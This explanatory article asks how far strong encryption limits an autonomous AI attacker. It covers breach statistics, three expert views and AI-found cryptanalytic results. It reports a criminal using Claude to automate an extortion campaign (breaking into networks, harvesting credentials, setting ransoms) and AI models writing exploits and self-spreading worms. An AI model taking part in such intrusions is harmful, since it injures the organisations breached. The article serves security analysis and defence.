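# Which security weaknesses an autonomous AI could exploit despite strong encryption

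## What encryption protects and how intruders get in anyway

Encryption turns readable data into text that is useless to anyone without the right key. Banks, hospitals, governments and phone makers rely on it to keep messages in transit and files on disk private, and the best current methods have survived decades of public attempts to break them. Intruders still get into computer systems every day, mostly by bypassing the encryption through a software bug, a password somebody gave away, or a carelessly set up server.

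That matters for judging what an autonomous AI could do. An autonomous AI is a system that plans and carries out many steps with tools, without a person directing each one. Strong encryption would firmly limit such a system if it had to defeat the encryption before it could do harm. How much encryption limits it in practice depends on which parts of a computer system are encrypted and how attackers reach the rest.

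### A browser connects to a bank

When a customer first opens a bank's website, the browser and the bank's server share no secret key, and every message between them crosses equipment that strangers run. The two sides have to agree on a key using messages that those strangers can read.

Public-key cryptography makes this possible. Each side has a private key, which it keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may see. In a toy version of one common method, Diffie–Hellman key exchange, a browser and a bank openly agree on a prime number, 23, and a base, 5. The browser picks a secret number, 6, raises 5 to that power, divides by 23 and sends only the remainder, which is 8. The bank picks 15 as its secret and by the same steps sends 19. The browser then raises 19 to the power 6, and the bank raises 8 to the power 15. After dividing by 23, both get a remainder of 2, which is their shared secret.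 An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 8 and 19 but neither secret number. To find the browser's, the eavesdropper must work out which power of 5 leaves a remainder of 8. That takes a minute with numbers this small, but no published method for ordinary computers can do it in any practical time when the prime has more than 600 digits. Many real connections use elliptic curves, a different mathematical setting in which the same method works with much shorter keys. Some now add ML-KEM, a post-quantum method, which should also resist attacks by quantum computers.

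Key agreement alone gives the browser a shared secret but does not verify who shares it. An impostor could sit between the customer and the bank, run a separate exchange with each, and read everything that passes between them. Digital signatures prevent this. The bank uses a long-term private key to sign the messages of the exchange, and the browser checks the signature with the bank's public key. That public key arrives in a certificate signed by a company the browser already trusts. An impostor without the bank's private key cannot produce a signature that passes the check.

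From then on, both sides use a symmetric cipher, which scrambles and unscrambles everything they send with the same secret key, including the password, the balance and the payment order. The standard cipher is AES. It is far faster than public-key methods, so those are used only at the start. Modern connections also attach a check value to each message so that the receiver can tell if anyone has altered it on the way.

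All of this protects the data between two points. At each end, the data has to be decrypted before anyone can use it. The browser decrypts the page to display it, so malicious software on the customer's laptop can read it too. The bank's server decrypts the payment order to carry it out, and while it does so, both the order and the key are in the server's memory. Banks also encrypt the disks on which they store records. This protects the records if someone steals a disk, but not if someone logs in with the password of a clerk who has permission to look up accounts, because the system decrypts records for whoever uses that login, whether or not they are the clerk.

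In IBM's 2026 breach study, 53 percent of organisations had failed to encrypt their sensitive data at rest and in motion, according to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*.

### Why nobody guesses the key

Cryptographers measure the strength of a method by its work factor, the number of operations the best known attack needs, usually written as a power of two. For a good symmetric cipher, that attack is roughly equivalent to trying every key.

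A 128-bit key has 2^128 possible values, or about 3.4 × 10^38. If an attacker had a billion machines each testing a billion keys a second, or 10^18 keys a second in total, trying every key would take 3.4 × 10^20 seconds. That is about ten trillion (10^13) years, nearly 800 times the present age of the universe. On average, the attacker would find the key halfway through, after about five trillion years. PostQuantum's *Why AI Cannot Break Modern Encryption*, an article on a consultancy's blog, makes a similar calculation with a total of one billion guesses a second and gets roughly 5 × 10^21 years.

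The cryptographer Bruce Schneier points out in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that adding one bit to a key requires only slightly more computing from the defender but doubles the attacker's work. So an AI that merely guesses faster, on more chips, does not threaten a 128-bit key.

But this calculation covers only guessing. It assumes that no better algorithm exists, which nobody has proved for any cipher in everyday use. Public-key methods show how much a better algorithm can matter, because their keys have mathematical structure that an attacker can use. A known shortcut makes it possible to break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key in around 2^128 operations instead of 2^256. Standards bodies rate a 2048-bit RSA key (RSA is an older public-key method that relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers) at only about 2^112. Users choose longer keys to make up for these shortcuts,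 which works as long as nobody finds another one. Analysts do sometimes find new weaknesses. They broke RC4, once a very widely used cipher, by using ordinary statistics to exploit a slight bias in its output, which should have been random. The search for such attacks is called cryptanalysis, and the calculation above doesn't address whether AI is now good enough at it to change the work factors.

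### The system around the cipher

Schneier, a cryptographer, has argued since 2000 that cryptography is necessary for security but not sufficient. As he put it in 2016, "math has no agency; it can't actually secure anything". Programmers have to implement the algorithm in software, which runs on an operating system and hardware, connects to a network, and relies on people to configure and use it. Any of these layers can fail even when the mathematics is sound.

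A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone do what the system should forbid, and an exploit is a working method of using it. For example, a flaw in SAP NetWeaver, a platform on which large companies run their business software, allowed outsiders to place files on the server without logging in. According to Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), the yearly report of Google's incident-response firm, at least four separate groups of attackers probably used the flaw in early 2025, when it was still a zero-day, meaning that SAP had no fix to offer. After SAP issued a patch in April 2025, it became a known flaw, one with a published fix that some systems have not installed, and Mandiant tracked six more groups using it. Even flawless encryption on the connection to the server would not have stopped these attacks, because the attackers' files would have travelled through the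 encrypted connection like any other visitor's.

Other weaknesses don't require a bug. A misconfiguration is a setting that leaves sound software open, such as a storage folder that anyone on the internet can read or an account with far more permissions than its owner needs. A legacy system is equipment or software still in use that its maker no longer supports or its owner cannot readily update, typically something like an old cellular modem at a mine or utility. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, cryptographic key, certificate or token. A token is a piece of data that keeps a user logged in or lets one program act on behalf of another. An intruder with a stolen credential gets his own properly encrypted session, because the server cannot distinguish him from the legitimate user.

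Organisations defend against all this with what can be called institutional security: rules about who may access what, regular patching, monitoring, a second person's approval for dangerous actions, and segmentation, which means dividing a network so that access to one part does not give access to the rest. Unlike a cipher, these controls have no work factor. Their strength varies between organisations, and from week to week as staff change and new flaws come out.

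### From foothold to goal

Most intrusions of any size go through recognisable stages, and encryption plays little part in stopping any of them.

An intruder first needs a foothold, meaning working access to some part of the network, often just one employee's account or one web server. Mandiant describes a criminal group, overlapping with the one publicly known as Scattered Spider, whose members phoned company help desks, pretended to be employees, and asked for password resets and changes to the login checks. When the help desk agreed, the callers gained a valid account as their foothold.

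The intruder then moves through the network, looking for other machines and for credentials stored on the ones already under control, and uses the credentials to reach accounts with broader access. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), a yearly study that pools cases from many organisations, lists network scanning and the extraction of stored passwords among the usual techniques. Intruders used to rely on custom malicious software to keep control from outside, but they increasingly install the remote-support programs that administrators use, which the organisation's filters often already allow. Among more complex intrusions, Verizon measured a 240 percent rise in this practice over the previous year, while traditional back doors became less common.

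The intruder may then copy data, spy quietly for months, or stop the business from operating. Ransomware appeared in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's data. In these attacks, the attackers encrypt the victim's files, or threaten to publish stolen ones, and demand money. Mandiant finds that ransomware crews now deliberately target backups and the systems that manage logins and virtual machines, so that the victim cannot recover without paying.

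Different people may handle different stages of an intrusion. Mandiant has seen one group gain a foothold and pass it to a second group in under 30 seconds. In 2025, however, intruders spent a median of 14 days in a network before anyone detected them, up from 11. So an organisation that fails to stop intruders at the first stage can still stop them at a later one, if it has segmented its network and someone is monitoring it.

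### How real break-ins begin

Verizon and Mandiant both try to establish how the intruder first got in, but their reports use quite different samples. Verizon collects anonymised cases from nearly a hundred contributors, including forensic firms, police forces and cyber insurers, and adds publicly disclosed incidents and its own investigations. Its 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025 and includes more than 22,000 confirmed breaches in 145 countries, meaning incidents in which data demonstrably reached someone unauthorised. The figures on entry are based on about 20,000 of these, because Verizon excluded breaches caused by employees' mistakes or misuse of their own access. Mandiant uses only targeted attacks that it investigated itself during 2025, in over 500,000 hours of work, and calculates the percentage for each entry route from the investigations in which it could identify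 the route.

| How the intruder first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exploited flaw | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (deceptive messages) | 16% | 6% (email) |
| Deception in live contact | 6% ("pretexting") | 11% (voice phishing) |
| Supplier or other third party | no entry share | 5% |
| Access that another intruder had already gained | not listed | 10% |
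| Compromised or malicious website | not listed | 8% |
| Insider | set aside | 6% |
| Other | not listed | 13% |

The two samples were gathered in very different ways but agree almost exactly on the top line, which makes it the most solid result in the table. Exploited flaws have ranked first in Mandiant's data for six years running. Their first place is new in Verizon's data, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that stolen credentials had never before lost the top spot in the report's 19 editions. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report 2026* (2026) gives no comparable breakdown but says most successful intrusions start from exposed services, weak identity controls and unpatched equipment at the edge of the network. Mandiant, Verizon and Rapid7 all sell security products, though it is hard to see how that would produce this agreement.

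Verizon's figure for breaches that began with credential abuse fell from 22 percent to 13 percent in a year, but part of the fall comes from a change in counting. The newer edition was the first to list pretexting as a separate entry route, and it moved some cases there that it would previously have counted as credential abuse. Without that change, the figure would have been 16 percent. The entry figure also understates how much credentials matter. Verizon found credential abuse at some point in 39 percent of breaches, more than any other technique on its list of entry methods, because intruders who get in through a flaw go on to collect passwords once inside.

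Verizon and Mandiant measure supplier involvement differently, so their figures are not directly comparable. Verizon reports that third parties had some involvement in 48 percent of breaches, up from 30 percent the year before, while Mandiant gives 5 percent. Verizon counts a breach if a supplier hosted the data, the intruder came in through a supplier's connection, or the flaw was in a product a supplier had sold. Under that last rule, most breaches that exploit a flaw also count as third-party breaches, so the 48 percent overlaps heavily with the 31 percent attributed to exploited flaws. Mandiant counts a case only when the attacker first got into one organisation's accounts or infrastructure and used them to reach another. It classes tampering with a supplier's software before it ships as "other".

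None of these figures gives the odds of an attack, either. Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who contributed an appendix to Verizon's report, warns that 48 percent of breaches involving ransomware does not mean a 48 percent chance of suffering it. An attack enters the data only if it succeeds, somebody notices it, and a contributor hears of it. Verizon says that publicly disclosed breaches are more likely to reach its dataset than classified ones, and that ransomware may be overrepresented because ransomware gangs advertise their victims. The stated margin of error, at most 0.9 percentage points for breaches, covers random sampling error but not these selection effects. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hired an outside response firm, so they probably overrepresent serious intrusions at places that can afford one.

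Both data sets end in 2025. Mandiant says attackers were using AI that year but does not consider it the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. The shares therefore describe what works for people, who have limited time and choose the easiest ways in. An AI attacker with different constraints might divide its efforts differently, though it would face the same networks.

### Does anyone get in by breaking the encryption?

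Neither Mandiant's report nor Verizon's lists broken encryption among the ways intruders got in. It is not one of Mandiant's named categories, nor is it among the examples Mandiant gives of "other" routes, which are software supply-chain tampering, brute force, server compromise, a trick that gets users to run malicious commands themselves, and an old type of database attack. "Brute force" here normally means guessing passwords, not trying the 2^128 possible keys of a cipher. Verizon's coding scheme has an entry for cryptanalysis, according to the mapping published by the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, so a contributor could record such a case. Cryptanalysis does not appear among the entry routes that Verizon reports.

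This is good evidence that broken encryption is not a common way into a network, but weaker evidence that it never happens. Verizon could not classify a large group of hacking and malware actions for lack of detail, though its analysts doubt that these include anything exotic. The bigger gap is that both surveys depend on a victim noticing something. Someone who recorded a bank's traffic from a cable and decrypted it elsewhere would leave no foothold, malicious software or strange login for the bank to notice. Breach surveys could not detect that kind of codebreaking, so any case for or against it has to rest on the mathematics.

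## Three views of how far strong encryption limits an AI attacker

People who have thought about AI attackers disagree about whether the mathematics behind strong encryption is safe and how much that matters. Three positions covered most of the debate in early December 2026. On the ordinary-security view, the mathematics holds, an AI has to come in by the same routes as earlier intruders, and diligent ordinary security closes most of those routes. On the cheap-bypass view, the mathematics also holds, but AI makes bypassing it so fast and cheap that weaknesses organisations used to tolerate become dangerous. On the unproven-mathematics view, encryption rests on unproven assumptions that AI may overturn. Several of the people quoted below hold parts of more than one view.

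### Ordinary security still works

Marin Ivezic, a former security chief at a Fortune Global 500 company who now runs a consultancy, makes the fullest case for ordinary security. The argument of his essay *AI Can Hack Everything?* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

1. AI has not broken any encryption method in wide use, so an AI attacker still needs a vulnerability, a misconfiguration or a stolen credential.
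2. The exploits that AI has written so far use familiar techniques. Once inside, an AI has to do what every intruder does: run code, keep its access, find other machines and reach them.
3. Each of those steps runs into controls that organisations already own, chiefly patching, segmentation, access rules and monitoring.
4. So an organisation that operates these controls properly will stop most AI attacks, just as it would stop most human ones.

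Much of Ivezic's evidence comes from Mythos, a model made by the AI company Anthropic. Mythos found a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD and wrote a working exploit for it, with no human help after the first instruction. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space set aside for it. He says he was teaching such techniques two decades ago, but that weeks of skilled work now take hours. He thinks defenders therefore have to detect and respond faster, but don't need a different kind of defence.

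Ivezic's main historical example is WannaCry, a worm (a program that copies itself from machine to machine) that infected more than 230,000 computers in 150 countries in a single day in May 2017. It exploited one flaw, for which a patch had been available for two months. Britain's National Audit Office found that most of the infected devices in the National Health Service ran a supported but unpatched version of Windows. Patching or properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out. Ivezic expects the next big worm to use AI and to succeed for the same reason. A Toronto-led team built such a worm in June 2026, and it adapted its attack to each machine it met. But the researchers had seeded their test network with known flaws, left it undivided and installed no intrusion detection.

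Ivezic also argues that cost will limit which software attackers search for flaws. A search of OpenBSD, an operating system known for careful security, cost under $20,000 with Mythos and produced several dozen findings. By his count, companies use hundreds of thousands of different software products, and searching 200,000 of them at $20,000 each would cost $4 billion. He concludes that attackers will concentrate on valuable targets and widely used products, and that most organisations will never face a campaign built around their own code. This is much more reassuring about a manufacturer's home-made ordering system than about the appliance its staff use to log in from home, because thousands of other firms run the same appliance and an attacker has to find the flaw only once.

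Ben Recht, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley and a critic of AI alarm, defends only the premise that the mathematics holds. In late November 2026, rumours spread that an AI company had broken RSA, but the result Anthropic published on 30 November was a theoretical quantum attack on lattice problems, the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM. Recht (2026), in *Cryptopocalypse*, called it a "total nothing result" because it would need an impossibly large quantum computer. He added that Peter Shor published a far more efficient quantum attack on RSA 32 years earlier, and people still use RSA. This is a fair reason not to panic about quantum attacks, but it is irrelevant to whether an AI could find an attack that runs on ordinary computers. Recht also doesn't discuss whether patching and monitoring would stop an AI intruder. The US National Security Agency (NSA) agrees with Ivezic on that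 question. The headline of a 3 September 2026 release in NSA's *Press Releases & Statements* describes basic "cyber hygiene" as effective against AI-enhanced targeting.

The conclusion depends heavily on the word "properly". Ivezic says that breaches happen when the controls an organisation has deployed don't work, and that the Toronto laboratory conditions fairly describe too many of the real company networks he has assessed. His argument gives a well-run organisation good reason to think it can cope, but it doesn't show how common such organisations are.

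### Going round the encryption becomes cheap

The easy-bypass view draws on an observation by Adi Shamir, a co-inventor of RSA. In his Turing Award lecture in June 2003, he set out three laws of security. The third is "Cryptography is typically bypassed, not penetrated" (*Turing Lecture by Adi Shamir*, 2004). He explained that he knew of no major security failure in which hackers had got in by heavy-duty cryptanalysis, because they usually had much easier methods (Kabay, *RSA founders give perspective on cryptography*, 2004). Shamir repeated the point years later at an industry conference. Threatpost's *'Fully Secure Systems Don't Exist'* illustrated it with the NSA, which probably employs more cryptographers than any other organisation. According to documents leaked by Edward Snowden, the agency still put its effort into subverting standards and finding ways round encryption.

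Shamir's remark is about relative difficulty. Attackers bypass a cipher because that is easier than breaking it, and they would switch to codebreaking if it became easier. In the same lecture, he predicted that AES would stay secure for the foreseeable future but that some public-key schemes and key sizes would be broken within a few years.

Another of his laws helps to explain why so many easy ways in exist: "To halve your vulnerability, you have to double your expenditure." Taken literally, this means that cutting exposure to an eighth costs eight times as much. Shamir offered it as a rule of thumb, not a measurement, but if it is even roughly right, every organisation will at some point stop paying and leave the remaining weaknesses open. It may reasonably judge that few people could exploit an obscure bug in an internal server, and that those few have better things to do. On the cheap-bypass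 view, AI undermines that judgement:

1. Attackers take the cheapest way in, which is almost never the encryption.
2. Organisations have been able to tolerate many weaknesses because skilled attackers were scarce.
3. AI supplies the skill cheaply, at machine speed and against many targets at once.
4. Defenders need time to install a fix, and an exploit may now arrive before they have done so.
5. So strong encryption limits an AI attacker very little, even if nobody ever breaks it.

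Schneier wrote the best-known version of this argument, *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), with the security specialists Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron. They point out that an AI that excels in speed, scale, scope or sophistication doesn't have to be a better hacker than the best humans. AI gives average criminals the biggest advantage because it reduces the skill, money and time an attack takes. Schneier and his co-authors think defenders can no longer assume that they will have time to patch a flaw once it becomes known, or that keeping its details quiet will stop attackers from using it. The month before the paper came out, a research team had shown that it could quickly reproduce hundreds of vulnerabilities from public information. The three co-authors also expect that AI could look for new vulnerabilities during an intrusion, work that human attackers have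 had to do months ahead.

Anthropic has supplied some of the evidence for this view. According to Schneier and his co-authors, the company reported in August 2025 that it had stopped a criminal who was using its model Claude to automate an entire extortion campaign. Claude explored networks, broke into them, harvested credentials, chose which data to steal and worked out how much to demand. Anthropic gains commercially if people think its models are powerful and loses if they think criminals rely on them, so it is hard to say which way its reports might be biased. The Mythos figures also fit the cheap-bypass view at least as well as they fit Ivezic's. He multiplies $20,000 by every product on the market, but an attacker interested in one operating system pays it only once, and $20,000 is not much money for a search of a carefully built system.

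The 2025 essay opens by saying that AI hacking will change everything, but it ends more cautiously. It calls its forecasts speculation and says the most skilled humans will probably keep an edge for now. It also says the same tools could help defenders. Developers could use AI to find and repair flaws before releasing software, and customers could write their own patches without waiting for the vendor, though it is unclear who would be responsible if a patch broke something. In June 2026, Schneier still thought it unclear whether attackers would exploit flaws faster than defenders could patch them. He also wrote that AI wasn't advancing cryptography. That was out of date by the end of July, when Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, but his argument about software doesn't depend on that claim.

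Ivezic and Schneier disagree less than their tone suggests, because Ivezic accepts that AI shortens the time defenders have. In 2017, a hospital that installed patches within six weeks was safe from WannaCry, because the worm came two months after the patch. If an AI can produce a working exploit the day after a patch comes out, the same hospital is exposed for about forty days. Whether six weeks still counts as diligent depends on how quickly a hospital can be patched.

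### The mathematics could fail

Ivezic and Schneier both build on the premise that the encryption survives. The argument against relying on that premise goes like this:

1. Nobody has proved that the problems behind public-key cryptography are hard. People trust them because years of trying have produced no fast method.
2. There are only a few such problems, and few people have studied them closely.
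3. AI systems now produce research-level mathematics, including new cryptanalysis.
4. When someone finds a better method, earlier estimates of how long an attack would take can turn out wrong by enormous factors.
5. So today's work factors are not a dependable limit on what an AI can do.

Public-key cryptography relies on only a few mathematical problems because it needs an unusual kind of calculation, one that anyone can do but that only the holder of the private key can practically undo. The main candidates are factoring (used in RSA), discrete logarithms (Diffie–Hellman and elliptic curves), lattice problems (ML-KEM and ML-DSA) and certain problems about error-correcting codes. A symmetric cipher such as AES doesn't need the mathematical structure that allows shortcuts against public-key methods, and its designers can make it as messy as they like, so the argument that an attacker could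 find such shortcuts is considerably weaker for AES.

The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which cryptographers launched in November 2026 to assess results like Anthropic's, seems to share the worry that public-key methods rest on too few designs. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) urges standards bodies to approve more methods with diverse designs, even if that means losing some efficiency. Steven Murdoch, a computer scientist at University College London, said there was "no obvious replacement" if lattice methods proved insecure, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *AI encryption scare ebbs, but new security fears emerge*.

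The best-known failed estimate concerns RSA. In August 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message that the inventors of RSA had encrypted with a 129-digit public key, now known as RSA-129, and offered $100 to anyone who could decrypt it. Ronald Rivest, one of the inventors, had estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years (4 × 10^16). Retellings, including Kabay's, usually apply this estimate to RSA-129 itself, but *The Magic Words Are Squeamish Ossifrage*, by Atkins, Graff and colleagues, traces it to a 125-digit number. Atkins, Graff and colleagues factored RSA-129 on 2 April 1994, and their paper's title is the decrypted message.

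They also tried to work out where Rivest's figure came from, since he no longer remembered. He had assumed a machine that could multiply two 125-digit numbers and take the remainder in a billionth of a second. In 40 quadrillion years, it would do about 1.3 × 10^33 such multiplications. Pollard's rho was probably the fastest method with a published analysis at the time, and it finds a prime factor p in about 4√p multiplications. For a 63-digit prime, that comes to at most 1.3 × 10^32, about a tenth as many. So Rivest may have miscounted the zeros, and his 1977 estimate should perhaps have been 4 quadrillion years.

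With a newer technique, the elliptic curve method, Rivest's imaginary machine would have had a fair chance of factoring RSA-129 after about 5 × 10^15 multiplications, which would take two months. Both calculations assume the same machine, so the whole improvement comes from better mathematics. It is a factor of more than 10^16, even after correcting the possible tenfold slip. Nobody had such a machine in 1994. Atkins and colleagues used another newer method, the quadratic sieve, and about 600 volunteers did most of the work on more than 1,600 ordinary computers in under 220 days.

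Rivest's figure was an estimate for the best method known in 1977, and it may have been nearly right for that method. It failed as a forecast because he could not allow for methods that nobody had invented. Every work factor for a key in use today has the same limitation. But RSA survived. RSA-129 is a 426-bit number, and the keys discussed in the 2026 rumours have 2,048 bits. Users also had 17 years to react as researchers invented faster methods. People who worry about AI fear an advance of that size arriving in weeks, possibly inside a company that keeps it secret.

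Scott Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, holds a moderate form of this view. In *Now It Can Be Told* (2026), written on 30 November just before Anthropic released its lattice papers, he recalls asking why the US standards body NIST had chosen lattices with extra algebraic structure in 2022. The structure allows shorter keys but makes it more likely that a clever algorithm for attacking them exists. He thinks the new result shows his fears were well founded, and that although the attack is hopelessly slow, people very often improve such algorithms. Anthropic interpreted the result more mildly, describing it in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) as "a limited signal" that someone could find weaknesses in structured lattices in future. Aaronson also wrote that there was no imminent danger to current encryption. He had heard only rumours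 of worse results hidden inside AI companies, which he could neither trace nor entirely dismiss.

Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a technology newsletter, went much further. In the Reuters story that The Straits Times carried, they say the world will reach a point at which "all digital cryptography must be redone" in "weeks or months, not years". They find it ominous that OpenAI's recent mathematical results included nothing on cryptography, though OpenAI may simply have found nothing to publish. The same story describes a less dramatic case from September 2026, in which an Anthropic engineer, Steve Weis, used Claude to help break an 896-bit RSA challenge. The effort took about ten days and thousands of powerful chips, and it did not yield a faster method.

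Three US agencies then gave some official support to the worry about undisclosed results. According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), they said on 2 December 2026 that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". That wording doesn't identify the systems, so it is unclear whether the agencies meant more than the lattice papers. A day later, *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence of AI having cracked modern encryption.

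### Where the views part

The unproven-mathematics view depends on whether the algorithms hold. A practical attack on RSA or elliptic curves at today's key lengths, running on ordinary computers, would settle the question immediately. Another year without one would be much weaker evidence, because the RSA-129 estimate also looked sound until new factoring methods arrived. If such an attack appeared, good ordinary security would not be enough. Ivezic concedes that segmentation can't make recorded traffic secret again and that a firewall can't repair a forged signature. He recommends crypto-agility, which means that an organisation knows where it uses each algorithm and can replace one in weeks instead of years.

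Ivezic and Schneier disagree mostly about whether fixes can outpace exploits. AI speeds up both, and much depends on whether attackers or defenders get good tools first. According to Ivezic, in July 2026 Project Glasswing was giving about 200 organisations access to Mythos to search their own code for weaknesses. It admitted only organisations whose infrastructure could affect more than 100 million people if compromised, which leaves out county hospitals and town utilities. The Toronto worm, by contrast, ran on a free model and a single graphics processor.

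It is also unclear whether test results carry over to defended networks. A worm that spreads through an undefended laboratory network shows that an AI can chain known weaknesses together when nobody is trying to stop it. People who think most real networks are well defended will discount this result heavily, but Ivezic's own experience gives some support to the view that most resemble the laboratory.

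Whether institutions apply the controls they already know about may matter more than any of the other questions. Ivezic could be right about what would stop an AI attacker, and the cheap-bypass view could still be right about what happens, if institutions leave patches uninstalled. Shamir predicted in 2003 that "Non-crypto security will remain a mess". The NSA's advice of 2 December 2026 depends on the same kind of diligence. According to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*, the NSA told agencies to isolate and monitor any system they cannot fix immediately, which an agency can do only if it knows which systems those are.

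## Can AI break the mathematics of encryption?

Cryptographers' security proofs for public-key methods are conditional. They show, for instance, that anyone who could break a particular scheme could also solve a particular lattice problem. Cryptographers assume that the lattice problem is hard, as they do for factoring, but no one has proved either assumption. Proving either would matter far beyond cryptography. Because anyone can check a factorisation by multiplying the factors, a proof that no fast factoring method exists would settle P versus NP, the best-known open problem in computer science. It asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

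Without a proof that an encryption method is secure, confidence in it rests on failed attempts to break it, and in some areas researchers have made few attempts. Schneier pointed out in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had spent decades failing to break lattice systems with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, wrote on his blog Cryptography Engineering in July 2026 that public-key methods offer AI "a lot of fertile ground" because so few people have studied them.

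Three months later, AI may have overturned a conjecture that computer scientists had relied on since 1999. The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the solver gets a list of conditions, each joining at most three yes-or-no variables with "or", and has to find settings that satisfy all of them. According to the hypothesis, the work grows exponentially with the number of variables, whatever the method. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, told AFP that they are helping to organise an independent review of both claims (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

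Disproving the hypothesis does not break any deployed cipher. Ryan Williams of MIT, who is also helping with the review, asked OpenAI early on whether the result affected encryption. He said the company had checked and was reasonably sure that the result broke nothing, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). But cryptographers have since built on the result, and one of their attacks concerns elliptic curves.

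### Why a faster method can be useless

Computer scientists usually compare methods by how the work grows as the problem gets bigger. An asymptotic improvement means that the new method takes less work once the problem is big enough, though it may still take more work at every size that anyone uses.

Suppose an old method needs 2^(n/2) steps for a key of size n, and a new one needs 2^(16 × (log₂ n)²). Both formulas are invented, but the second has the same general shape as the running time of the lattice attack that Anthropic published in November.

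| Key size n | Old method | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 2^128 | 2^1,024 |
| 4,096 | 2^2,048 | 2^2,304 |
| 65,536 | 2^32,768 | 2^4,096 |

The new method is a great theoretical advance because the computation it needs grows much more slowly with key size. But it is useless against a key of size 256, and would be even if computers became a trillion times faster. Judging whether an attack is usable requires knowing how many operations, how much memory and how much data from the victim it needs at the key sizes people actually use, and whether it needs a quantum computer.

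The word "broken" adds to the confusion because cryptographers often apply it to a method once anyone finds an attack that takes less work than the designers promised. If someone reduced the work needed to attack a method from 2^128 operations to 2^110, specialists would call the method broken. Yet the billion machines imagined earlier, together doing 10^18 operations a second, would need about 41 million years to finish the attack. An attack requiring 2^80 operations would take them two weeks.

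Researchers do sometimes find attacks that work against full-size keys. One such attack broke SIKE, a candidate in NIST's earlier search for post-quantum methods, in an hour on a laptop.

### What Claude Mythos Preview found in July 2026

HAWK was a proposed digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition for new post-quantum signatures after two years of expert review. It relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points, and uses ones with hundreds of dimensions. Roughly, HAWK's public key describes a simple grid in disguise, and the private key removes the disguise.

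A symmetry of a grid is a way of moving it so that it lands exactly on itself. Turning a square grid by 90 degrees is an obvious one. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a less obvious symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not established whether anyone could find one efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos found one. This symmetry lets an attacker work on a problem with roughly half as many dimensions. The computation needed to solve such problems grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension roughly halves the exponent.

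For HAWK-256, a small test size that the designers had offered as a target, the expected number of operations needed to recover the private key fell from 2^64 to 2^38. If each operation took a billionth of a second, the time would fall from 585 years to less than five minutes. Real operations take longer, and according to Cryptography Engineering, the demonstration code runs in a few hours. For HAWK-512, a size meant for real use, the number fell from 2^150 to at most 2^108 by the designers' own counting method, which is still too many for anyone to carry out. Doubling the key size would have restored the original margin, but small, fast keys were the main reason to use HAWK, and its designers withdrew it within days of the announcement.

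The attack took about 60 hours to find, develop and verify, and cost roughly $100,000 in model use. The researcher running the project knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. Several copies of the model worked in parallel. One started on the decisive idea but dropped it as infeasible. Another found a way to make it work, and the two exchanged messages until they agreed.

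Green considers this the more important of the two July results. It worries him that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools than the reviewers had made. Because the code recovers keys, nobody has to take Anthropic's word for it. The result is weaker evidence about RSA, which people have been attacking for almost fifty years.

Mythos's other main result is an improvement to the best attack on a shortened version of AES. With 128-bit keys, AES scrambles its input by repeating the same set of steps, called a round, ten times. The improved attack works on a version with seven rounds. Researchers routinely attack shortened versions to see how much safety margin is left.

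Attacks of this type build a huge table of partial results in advance and then look for matches, which saves time but uses more memory. In the earlier attack, one stage had to try 256 possible values of something the attacker didn't know. Mythos devised a fingerprint, which it named a Möbius Bridge, that is the same whichever value is right, so the attacker no longer has to try them all. The fingerprint is slower to compute, but Mythos found other savings, and the new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the earlier one, depending on how speed is measured.

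None of this helps anyone read encrypted files. The attacker would first have to get the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing under the secret key. At a billion messages a second, that would take more than 10^15 years, nearly 100,000 times the age of the universe. The attack then needs another 2^89 operations. Green notes that nobody can run it, so even the speed-up is only theoretical.

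The main lesson of the AES work is that an attack can take longer to check than to find. At first Claude kept concluding that the task was impossible, and a researcher had to tell it repeatedly to look for something worth publishing. Claude found the attack in about a week, but two researchers then needed nearly a month to convince themselves that it was correct. Anthropic expects human checking to become the bottleneck in cryptography, as it already is in fixing software bugs.

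AI may make more progress against less famous ciphers. LEA, a cipher for small, low-powered devices, has 24 rounds. The best published attack on a 13-round version needed 2^98 pairs of messages and 2^86 operations. Anthropic says that Mythos reduced this to fewer than 2^30 messages and under an hour on a desktop computer. The company had not finished analysing the result in July, and the attack still falls eleven rounds short of the full cipher. But the improvement was far larger than the one on AES, which more people have studied.

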